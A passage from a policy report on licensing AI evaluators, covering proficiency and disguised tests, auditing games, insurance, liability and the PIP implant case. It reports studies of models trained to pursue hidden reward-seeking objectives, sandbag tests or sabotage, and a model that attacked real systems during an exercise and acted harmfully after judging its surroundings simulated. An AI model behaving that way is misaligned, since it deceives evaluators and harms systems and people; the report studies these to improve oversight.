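| Watched audit of a client | Probably admitted | Refused for lack of a client |
| Watched test of a public model | Probably admitted | Probably admitted |
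| Serious faults found in earlier work | Refused | Admitted |
| Test on systems with known faults | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

The firm would probably pass every check except the last two. A watched audit would expose the firm only if the system had a serious fault and the observers noticed it.

The firm could reply that its clients' systems had no serious faults, but that is unlikely with so many systems. If one in ten had a serious fault, an evaluator that always found such faults would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of finding none in 30 systems. With five systems, the chance would be 59%, and a clean record would be little evidence against the firm. The firm may also have worked mainly for careful developers, or found faults and left them out of its reports. Before refusing the firm, the licensing body should ask for the test records behind a few of its reports and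 have another evaluator repeat some of the tests.

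## Testing applicants on systems with known faults

A licensing body can count the faults an applicant misses by giving it systems whose faults the body already knows, whereas it can only guess the number from qualifications and observed audits. Laboratories have long taken this kind of test, and researchers have begun to set similar ones for people and software that examine AI models.

### Proficiency testing in laboratories

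In a proficiency test, an organizer sends laboratories samples whose contents it knows, then compares the laboratories' results with the true values. The US Geological Survey's *Proficiency Testing* calls these "blind samples" because the laboratory doesn't know what is in them. US law requires clinical laboratories to take such tests and, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, requires no other outside measure of their performance. Crime laboratories need them for accreditation, for example under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories.

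Laboratories usually know which samples belong to a proficiency test, so they can repeat a measurement or give the sample to their best analyst. *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared how up to 42 certified laboratories measured lead in announced test samples and in portions of the same samples disguised as patient specimens. The laboratories gave unacceptable results for 4.5% of the announced samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. In the first phase of the study, seven of 22 laboratories passed on the announced samples but would have failed on the disguised ones.

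EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) reports a similar result for lead in dust and paint. All the laboratories in this pilot study had given acceptable results on an announced test. Their clients then hid samples from the same batches in ordinary shipments, and about 11% of the results fell outside the announced test's acceptable range. Each laboratory had analyzed only one announced sample of each type, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake on that test. For each type of sample, all the errors came from three or four of the ten laboratories.

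Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories take special care with announced samples, but that most of the differences are too small to matter to patients. An announced test is a poor guide to ordinary work because of this extra care, even though the care is not fraud.

### What a disguised test adds

An announced test measures what an evaluator can do when it tries hard and has no client to please. The evaluator knows that the licensing body supplied the system, so it gains by reporting a fault. In a disguised test, the system appears to come from a paying developer, and the evaluator could lose its next contract by reporting the fault. Passing therefore requires both the skill to find the fault and the honesty to report it.

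A licensing body can partly separate competence from honesty by using both announced and disguised tests. An evaluator that finds 18 of 20 faults in an announced test but reports only 10 of 20 similar faults in a disguised one probably has the skill. In the disguised test, it may have been careless, spent too little time or wanted to please the client. Its working notes can help show which, because a fault that appears in the notes but not in the report is a sign of dishonesty.

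Disguised tests are hard to organize because somebody has to act as the client. The EPA study had to recruit clients and pay for their analyses. The Houston crime laboratory has an easier task because its quality division can make up cases that look like police submissions. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that the laboratory aims to slip about one such case a month into the firearms section's work.

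To disguise a test, an AI licensing body would probably need a real developer to submit a faulty model under its own name, since an unknown company with a powerful model would look suspicious. New evaluators may have no clients yet, so disguised tests suit license holders better than applicants. The body could make consent to such tests a condition of the license without announcing their dates. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment likewise knew that someone might repeat their measurements, but not when.

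### The made-up hip implant

In October 2012 the medical journal *BMJ* and the British newspaper the *Daily Telegraph* published an undercover investigation of European notified bodies. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), which carries the journal's press release, reporters invented an all-metal hip modeled on a real one that had been recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked what certification would cost. They had written in the hip's dossier that tests showed it produced potentially toxic levels of metal in the body.

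Several bodies seemed more interested in winning the business than in the danger:

- An official at ITC, a Czech body, said it was on the manufacturer's side and not the patients'.
- EVPU, a Slovak body, was prepared to "cross the line" and advise the applicant, despite a European ban on direct consulting.
- An employee of a Turkish body called certification a "money making business" in which bodies lowered their standards to attract work.
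- A Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed.

Some bodies were willing to omit crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. They quoted fees ranging from €2,750 to €50,000. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that the hip received provisional approval in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and that one body's fee depended on whether the hip passed. California's SB 813 forbids IVOs to accept fees that depend on the result.

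ITC replied that it had complied with the law. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that SGS, another certifier, said its technical review would have exposed the problem and kept the hip off the market. In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, the notified bodies' association said the newspaper's report raised questions about three bodies. The association also made its previously voluntary code of conduct compulsory for members.

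SGS's reply has some merit, because a quotation or a provisional approval is not a certificate. The investigation can't show what share of the 14 bodies would have certified the hip. To learn that, a licensing body would have to pay for complete assessments and wait for the decisions. The reporters also put the danger in the dossier, so noticing it took little skill. They mainly tested whether a certifier would turn down a sale because of a known danger, and the worst answers came from organizations that were already official notified bodies.

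### Auditing exercises on AI models

Researchers create an AI model with a known fault by training an ordinary model to misbehave in a particular way. In an "auditing game", people or software then try to identify the fault without being told what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The model had learned to seek high scores from the automated system that rated its answers, even where its makers did not want this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered this hidden objective. The result shows that auditors can find a planted objective, but four teams are too few to establish how often. Three successes in four attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%.

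The game also lacked clean models designed to provoke false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners added them. The fault in this game was sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test and so can look less dangerous than it is. A team of three or four specialists received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the team had correctly classified one of the five, a sandbagging model. It had missed the other and wrongly accused all three clean models, which had harmless oddities such as switching languages.

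The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

Anthropic had much better results when it tested its own auditing procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the company had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two clean models. But these saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, whereas the makers of the British test were trying to defeat the auditors. The difference in scores, one out of five in the British test and five out of five in Anthropic's, is therefore weak evidence of which auditors were better.

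Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test for automated auditors. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 faults, such as inventing citations, always flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its fault. The researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right.

| Exercise | Who searched | Result |
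|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three found the hidden objective |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One team, 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team, 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an auditing agent | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |
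| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent that could only chat with the model | Right in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same agent with the most helpful tool | Right in 58.0% of runs |

The agent's success depended heavily on the fault. When it could only chat, it recognized an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. A licensing test that contained mostly faults as easy to recognize as the first would make nearly every applicant look competent.

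Tools that produced useful clues on their own often failed to help the agent. Sometimes it didn't use them, and sometimes it followed false leads or misread good evidence. For example, it had a description of a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, but mistook the enthusiasm for flattery. A licensing body should therefore test the whole evaluator, including its staff and tools, and not accept a tool's published score as proof that the evaluator can use it.

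### Differences between government testers

Even competent testers can get different results from nominally the same test. Several governments' AI institutes run joint exercises to compare and improve their methods. After a pilot exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes listed as its first lesson that "small methodological differences can have a large impact". For instance, if one tester lets a model write longer answers than another does, the two may report different failure rates even if neither made a mistake.

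Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. A second exercise set out to compare AI graders with human ones in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). In a later report on testing how AI agents handle sensitive data, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes note that human and automated grading can be inconsistent because opinions differ about a task and its context (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026). An agent that forwards a customer's address to a delivery company may be doing its job or leaking private information, depending on what the customer agreed to.

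The type of task matters too. The network's third exercise tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). UK AISI, the British institute, reports that the highest share of safe results in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for another. An earlier exercise with conversational tasks had reached about 99%, though the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and data. Still, an evaluator that lets a model act could reasonably fail it even if another evaluator had reasonably passed it after only talking to it.

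A licensing body should not fail an applicant merely because its figures differ from the body's own. If the body measures harmful answers in 3% of conversations and the applicant measures 5%, both may be right. Whether the applicant found a planted fault is a clearer test, provided the instructions specify the setting in which the fault matters. Before setting a pass mark, the body could try the test on several teams whose skill it already has reason to trust.

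### The number of faults and the pass mark

A test with too few faults leaves much of the result to luck. Suppose a licensing body plants n faults and requires applicants to find at least m of them. If an evaluator has the same chance p of finding each fault, and finding one does not affect its chances with the others, then its chance of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

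Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults out of n. With five faults and a pass mark of four, an evaluator that finds 90% of faults has a 92% chance of passing. The probability that it finds all five is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and the probability that it finds exactly four is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.33.

| Share of faults the evaluator normally finds | 5 faults, pass mark 4 | 20 faults, pass mark 16 |
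|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% pass | 96% pass |
| 75% | 63% pass | 41% pass |
| 60% | 34% pass | 5% pass |

The pass mark is 80% in both tests, but the longer one is much better at keeping out weak evaluators. If the 60 reliable applicants in the earlier example each find 90% of faults and the 40 unreliable ones each find 60%, about 55 reliable and 13 unreliable applicants pass the short test, so 80% of license holders are reliable. About 57 reliable and two unreliable applicants pass the long test, which raises the share to 97%. Neither test is much use for judging an evaluator that finds 75% of faults, because that rate is too close to the pass mark.

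Twenty faults are a weaker test if they resemble one another. If the test has only five kinds of fault in four versions each, an evaluator that recognizes one version may recognize all four. In that case, finding 16 faults requires recognizing only four of the five kinds, and the weak evaluator's chance of passing goes back up to 34%. The 56 models of Sheshadri and colleagues contain only 14 different faults, so they provide less independent evidence than 56 models with different faults would.

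Retakes also help weak applicants. An evaluator with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The licensing body should limit attempts, use new faults each time and count earlier failures.

### Clean systems and inconclusive answers

An evaluator that declares every system faulty would find all 20 faults, so the test must also include clean systems to expose it. If the body adds ten of these and allows at most one false alarm, an evaluator that wrongly flags 5% of clean systems has a 91% chance of meeting this requirement. One that wrongly flags 30% has a 15% chance.

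The extra requirement also makes the test harder for good applicants. An evaluator that finds 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of clean systems would pass both parts 87% of the time (0.96 × 0.91). About one in eight such evaluators would fail by chance, which is a reason to allow one retake.

It is hard to be sure that a "clean" model has no faults. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove faults their models had before the training, so an auditor could report a real problem that was not on the answer key. The licensing body should check any unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm, and give the applicant credit if the fault is real.

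The scoring rules must also cover applicants that decline to give a verdict. Neuman and colleagues found that in Houston's 51 disguised cases, firearms examiners never wrongly said that two items came from the same gun or from different guns, but they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of true matches and 74% of true non-matches. The laboratory accepted these answers because some bullets were in poor condition and others were deliberately hard to compare. An AI evaluator could likewise avoid every false pass by answering "inconclusive" in every difficult case, but its clients would learn nothing from those answers.

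Scurich and Albright (2026) argue in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that proficiency tests should score every answer, including inconclusive ones. A simple rule for AI evaluators would be to count an inconclusive answer about a planted fault as a miss. The licensing body could still report such answers separately, since admitting uncertainty does less harm than certifying a dangerous system.

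A thorough test takes a lot of time. If an applicant spent as long on each system as the British team did in its first phase, 30 systems would take 960 person-hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. The body could save time by planting several faults in the same system, but one fault might then hide or reveal another.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

An evaluator that is good at finding planted faults may be worse at finding faults that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used several training methods, then tried to detect each quirk by examining the model's internal workings. Success varied greatly with the training method, even when the models showed the quirk about equally often. Quirks from the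 more realistic method were often harder to detect, so a test that uses a less realistic method could overstate an evaluator's ability. The results may differ for evaluators that only ask a model questions.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined published models that had learned a secret rule for deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. Their conversation quality averaged about 86% of the original model's. Some could no longer explain their decisions, so auditors lost clues that a normal model would provide. Another damaged model kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. An applicant might notice that such a model had been specially trained without being able to identify the fault.

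Planted faults can bias the test in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely in training. Taylor and colleagues note that theirs may be harder to find than accidental ones, because their makers wanted to fool the auditors. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted faults help as much with natural ones.

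A licensing body can reduce these problems but not remove them. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model reliably shows the fault, keeps its general abilities and otherwise behaves like the original. The body could also plant faults in several ways and include old versions of commercial models in which the developer later found a serious fault. Those faults are real, but the body would have to choose ones the developer had never made public.

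### Leaked answers and easy tests

A test on known faults becomes useless once applicants also know the faults. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that human auditors can't repeat an auditing game after they learn the answer. They have published their own models, so those models are good for practice but unsuitable for an examination. Accountants at EY shared the answers to an ethics exam for years, and applicants for an AI license would have a similar incentive.

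Even a partial leak can make the test much easier to pass. Suppose an evaluator that normally finds 60% of faults learns eight of the 20 in advance. It then needs to find only eight of the other 12, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 44%. The licensing body therefore needs a steady supply of new faults, but it also has to keep each new test about as hard as the last one. Otherwise, who gets a license will depend on when they took the test.

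Commercial pressure can make tests too easy. Scurich and Albright describe a company that sells proficiency tests to firearms examiners, who usually have error rates of 1% or less. The company's president has acknowledged pressure to make the tests easier. One of its 2023 tests was unusually hard because three bullets had the same general features as the sample but came from a different gun. Examiners wrongly matched these bullets to the sample about 19% of the time, so their usual low error rates reflected the ease of the tests more than their skill.

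If AI evaluators could choose among competing test providers, they would have a reason to pick the one with the easiest test. The licensing body should own the test or hire a provider that does not depend on applicants for its income. The licensing body should also grade applicants against the planted faults rather than the majority's answer, since most applicants may have missed the same fault.

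### Dangers without an answer key

A licensing body can't check an applicant's findings against a known answer for some of the most serious dangers. It can train a model to invent citations and be confident that the model does so, but it can't be as confident about whether a new model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, because nobody can safely let beginners try. Nobody knows for certain, either, how a model would behave in a future situation where it could escape human control. Taylor and colleagues limited their game to tasks with clear correct answers, and warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended tasks.

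The body can still test some of the skills needed to investigate these dangers. For example, it could check whether an applicant can get a model to reveal harmless information it has learned to withhold. Passing would show that the applicant can draw out hidden knowledge, but not that it can judge how much a real weapon-maker would benefit, which requires knowledge of biology and of what beginners find difficult. The license could therefore list the kinds of fault the evaluator passed on, much as Ohio's bill would limit each license to the risks for which the applicant has an adequate plan.

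## Requiring insurance, bonds or capital

Even an evaluator that does well on planted faults will sometimes certify a dangerous system. A solvency criterion can ensure that injured people get paid, and it can make the evaluator more careful by putting its own money at risk. These two purposes need separate treatment because insurance is good at paying victims but can make an evaluator less careful.

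### When a false pass is worth the risk

Suppose an evaluator gains g from a false pass, for example through a repeat contract or by skipping expensive tests. The system could cause harm D, and p is the chance that this happens and a court makes the evaluator pay. If the evaluator can lose at most w, its expected loss is p times the smaller of D and w. The false pass is a bad bargain only if:

p × min(D, w) > g

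The limit w is central to what economists call the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

If an evaluator has nothing to lose except a $500,000 bond, the sum Nevada requires, and p is 5%, its expected loss from a false pass is $25,000. A developer may be able to offer it $200,000 in future work, in which case the evaluator would need at least $4 million at stake before honesty paid better. If the system causes $100 million in harm, the bond covers 0.5% of it.

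Doubling either the bond or p (to 10%) would raise the expected loss to $50,000. A state can raise p without requiring evaluators to hold more capital, for instance by making them keep test records that an injured person can use in court.

The same limit affects careless evaluators. Suppose extra tests cost $60,000 and reduce the chance of a $100 million harm from 1% to 0.5%, which makes them worth $500,000 to society. Under strict liability, the evaluator pays for the harm however careful it was. But if it has only $2 million at stake, running the tests lowers its expected payment by only $10,000. Even with $8 million at stake, the reduction is only $40,000, so the evaluator will skip the tests.

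Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which the evaluator pays only if it took too little care, gives the evaluator a stronger incentive to take care. If the extra tests count as proper care, running them eliminates its 1% risk of liability. With $8 million at stake, that saves it an expected $80,000, more than the tests cost. However, a court has to know what proper care is, and AI evaluation has few agreed standards.

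### Insurance, bonds and capital compared

| Requirement | What injured people can collect | Effect on the evaluator's care |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | Up to the policy's limit, unless an exclusion applies | Can weaken it if the insurer doesn't check the evaluator's work |
| Surety bond | Up to a fixed sum, which all claimants may have to share | Strengthens it, because the surety can normally reclaim the money from the evaluator |
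| Minimum capital | Whatever the firm still has when the claim succeeds | Strengthens it, up to the amount of capital |

Insurance can pay out far more than a small firm owns. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, their expected loss is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which may discourage them from a risky activity that isn't worthwhile. The effect of insurance on how much care a firm takes depends on what the insurer can observe about the firm's conduct.

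An insurer that can observe how careful its clients are will charge careful clients less. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves a client $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. But if the insurer can't observe care, the premium stays the same whatever the client does, and the insurer bears most of the loss. In Shavell's 1986 model, people with compulsory full insurance take no care if the insurer can't observe them. Real policies usually have a deductible, which weakens the effect.

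An insurer can easily confirm that an AI evaluator has written procedures and enough computing power, but finding out whether a tester stopped testing after the first reassuring answer is much harder. Testing evaluators on systems with known faults could help, because an insurer could then charge an evaluator that misses 40% of faults more than one that misses 10%.

Liability policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, so an evaluator that knowingly issues a false certificate may have to compensate victims with its own money. That preserves its incentive to be honest, but victims may go uncompensated if the evaluator can't pay.

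A licensing body also can't count on evaluators to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Small evaluators have the same reason to stay underinsured.

### Evidence from accountants' liability

Auditors of company accounts have faced this kind of liability for decades. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models their fees as payment for both the information in the audit and a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit turns out to be substandard. A rich auditor can therefore charge more than a poor one even if it finds no more errors. By the same reasoning, a high fee for an AI audit may partly reflect the evaluator's ability to pay compensation.

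A later model in *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) predicts that once auditors are allowed to incorporate, the wealthiest do so and take wealth out of their firms. A licensing body that checks an evaluator's capital only at entry could miss these withdrawals. It would need regular accounts, or a guarantee from the owners or parent company.

Studies of actual audits give mixed results. In 1995 the US Congress made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found that auditors were afterwards less likely to have warned about companies that went bankrupt. In China, Michael Firth, Phyllis Mo and Raymond Wong found that audit firms whose partners had unlimited personal liability reported more conservatively than limited-liability firms. But Clive Lennox and Bing Li found no clear drop in audit quality after British firms adopted a legal form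 that protects partners' personal assets.

The American and Chinese results suggest that liability makes auditors more willing to give bad news, but auditors who fear liability may also issue needless warnings. The British result may differ because a large audit firm has its own capital and reputation to lose even when its partners' personal assets are protected. A new AI evaluation company with few assets has neither capital nor a reputation to lose.

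More liability can also do harm outside the audit. The model in Deng and Shibano (2012), *Auditors' Liability, Investments and Capital Markets*, predicts that greater auditor liability leads to fewer audit failures but also fewer profitable new investments. In AI, the comparable danger is that evaluators refuse good systems or charge more for a certificate than small developers can afford.

### The PIP breast implants

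The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a large and wealthy German notified body. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received them, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, describes TÜV's work in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). In October 1997 TÜV approved PIP's quality system for designing, making and inspecting implants, and later renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it certified the implant's design, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. It issued a second design certificate in May 2009.

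By then PIP had been cheating for years, having begun to fill implants with an unapproved gel in October 2002. In 2004 it made about 20,000 implants but bought no Nusil gel. It kept its purchases of the unapproved gel out of its purchasing database, but did not falsify the entries for Nusil.

TÜV's auditors looked at PIP's purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. They could have discovered the fraud by comparing how much Nusil gel PIP had bought with how many implants it had made, or by asking Nusil how much it had delivered. They also never arrived unannounced. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the appeal court concluded that a surprise visit would have exposed it.

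The auditors did notice other problems. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) mentions serious and recurring faults in sterilization and complaint handling. The auditors played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. Most of them worked for TÜV's French subsidiary, which had grown close to PIP and also managed the commercial side of the relationship, including TÜV's fees. TÜV therefore failed on independence as well as competence.

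French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The women then sought compensation from TÜV.

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable; €3,400 each to about 1,700 women as a first payment |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned; case sent to Paris |
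| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in a second case | Liable; €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable for the period from September 2006; first payments of €3,000 to €6,000 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault confirmed in both cases; disputes over the period of liability sent to Lyon |

*Prothèses mammaires PIP* (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2015) reports that TÜV had already paid €5.8 million when the Aix court cleared it. It adds that the women technically had to repay the money, though TÜV had not decided whether to ask for it. The figures for the second case come from DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In early 2023, the Aix court awarded 13 women individual sums averaging €16,555, according to their lawyers in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

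The main legal dispute was over how much a notified body has to check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps when they have signs that a device may not meet the requirements. TÜV argued that it had seen no such signs. The French courts decided that the missing gel was a sign. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites later French rulings that a certifier in this position can be liable.

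German courts were slower to help patients. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) rejected a woman's claim for €40,000 in 2017, according to DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017). In *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), the same court accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients even though they have no contract with it.

PIP's own insurance also had gaps. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that French courts ordered its insurer, Allianz, to pay, although Allianz said that the authorities had forced it to cover PIP and that PIP had deceived it. The policy covered only harm in France. DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* reports that a German patient challenged this limit before the EU's Court of Justice and lost.

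TÜV's wealth helped the women who won. A certifier with only a $500,000 bond could have offered 400,000 patients $1.25 each. But even TÜV could not easily have compensated everyone. At €16,555 each, 400,000 claims would cost €6.6 billion, about 27 times the €242.3 million operating profit that TÜV Rheinland's *Today for Tomorrow* reports for 2025.

The case also shows that a certifier with a lot to lose can still miss an obvious discrepancy. TÜV may have thought p was close to zero, because nobody had established that patients could sue a notified body. The French courts didn't confirm that it was at fault until 2023. We can't tell from one failure how many others the fear of liability prevented. But a licensing body that had examined TÜV's accounts in 2004 would have found no reason to refuse it a license.

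### Financial resources and credit ratings

The US Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 made financial strength a condition of registration for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. The Securities and Exchange Commission must refuse to register an agency that lacks "adequate financial and managerial resources" to produce ratings consistently and with integrity. This requirement mainly protects the agency's work, since an agency close to bankruptcy would find it hard to turn down a client. The act doesn't require agencies to set aside money to compensate investors who rely on a bad rating.

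Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch easily had the resources. The Securities and Exchange Commission registered all three in September 2007, two months after Moody's and Standard & Poor's began downgrading mortgage securities on a large scale. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

The agencies that made the errors in those ratings met the new criterion, so it couldn't be used to separate reliable agencies from unreliable ones. Because the ratings predate registration under the act, they don't show that the criterion failed to change the agencies' behavior. The act also barred the commission from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so the commission had little opportunity to test competence.

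The rating agencies could afford to pay for their mistakes. Standard & Poor's settled government claims over its ratings for about $1.4 billion in 2015, Moody's settled for about $864 million in 2017, and both stayed in business. But issuers paid for the ratings and could take their business to a competitor, so the gain from a generous rating was immediate, while any penalty was uncertain and years away.

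### Insurance for AI evaluators in 2026

A state that wants AI evaluators to carry insurance has to consider whether insurers will sell it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion of almost any use or development of AI for several kinds of policy, including professional liability.

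An evaluator would normally use professional liability insurance to cover a negligent report. With an exclusion like Berkley's, an AI evaluator could show a licensing body a valid $10 million policy that didn't cover its main business.

Specialist insurance for AI is also appearing. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI systems perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard and audits against it. These products are mainly for companies that build or use AI, but they could still improve evaluation, because an insurer that pays when a certified system fails wants an accurate audit.

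Insurers have little data for pricing evaluators' coverage, because they usually estimate risk from past claims and AI evaluators have produced few. Claims could also arrive together. If an evaluator overlooks a fault in a model that 5,000 companies use, all of them may suffer losses in the same week.

A requirement for "appropriate" insurance, as in Article 31 of the EU's AI Act, leaves the licensing body to judge these details. It should read the policy itself and check at least four terms:

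- The policy expressly covers AI evaluation, including errors in reports and certificates.
- It covers injured outsiders as well as the evaluator's clients.
- It applies wherever customers use the certified system, unlike PIP's policy.
- It covers claims that arrive years after the mistake, even if the evaluator has closed. TÜV's auditors missed the gel shortage in November 2004, and the first appeal ruling against TÜV came in February 2021, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021).

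### Nonprofits and university groups

High capital requirements could exclude the nonprofit laboratories and university groups that do some of the most skilled testing. Shavell calls a minimum asset rule "undiscriminating" for a similar reason. In his example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars in damage, but accidents are so rare that the expected harm is only $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude operators that could easily pay for the expected harm.

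Suppose a university group has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making a mistake that causes $100 million in harm. Its expected harm is $10,000 a year, which it could probably pay from a research grant, but it could never put up $5 million in capital. If the group is better at finding faults than the firms that can meet such a requirement, excluding it makes certificates less reliable. Relatedly, in Shavell's 2005 model, the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm a license holder could cause.

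Supporters of strict solvency rules can reply that an injured person needs compensation whether the evaluator was a university or a corporation. A pooled fund, which each evaluator paid into according to its risk, could compensate victims when an evaluator couldn't. Car insurers in New Jersey have long financed such a fund for people injured by uninsured drivers. But 20 evaluators that each paid $10,000 a year would raise only $200,000 annually, so their fund would need a cap on payouts or a government guarantee.

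A government could also take on the liability, as Article 31 allows for notified bodies. This would suit a public university, whose debts the state might have to cover anyway.

Both solutions weaken an evaluator's incentive to be careful, because others pay for its mistakes. To counter this, a fund could make each member pay the first part of any claim, perhaps 5% of its annual revenue, so that a small group would lose a painful but affordable sum. The fund could also charge more to members who miss more planted faults, so that a careful university group would pay less than a careless company of the same size.

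## Extra requirements for evaluators of the most advanced AI

Licensing gets harder when evaluators test a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, or a large team of AI agents built on one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, observed in 2025 that few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely. They rely on a handful of developers for access, for former employees who know how the models work, and sometimes for money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that developers would pay into. Like the central payment in Gujarat, this would make evaluators less dependent on any one client. But the Forum would start the fund, and if it also chose who got grants, evaluators might hesitate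 to criticize its members.

An evaluator can become less competent without changing anything it does, because its methods can become outdated within months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use the open internet in cybersecurity tests because it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the institute did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved.

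Models may also behave differently under test. After Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic recreated the situation as a simulation for an assessment in September 2026. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The 30% figure may therefore overstate the danger outside a test, but it may also indicate a real danger, since Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. A competent evaluator has to report this uncertainty along with the figure.

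### The EU code of practice

The AI Act does not require a notified body for general-purpose models, but a voluntary code of practice sets criteria for outside evaluators of the most capable ones. Developers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of the code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model as well as testing it themselves.

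The glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. It does not specify how much money amounts to dependence, or whether free computing power counts. California's SB 813 has a similar criterion but covers financial ties in its conflict-of-interest rule instead.

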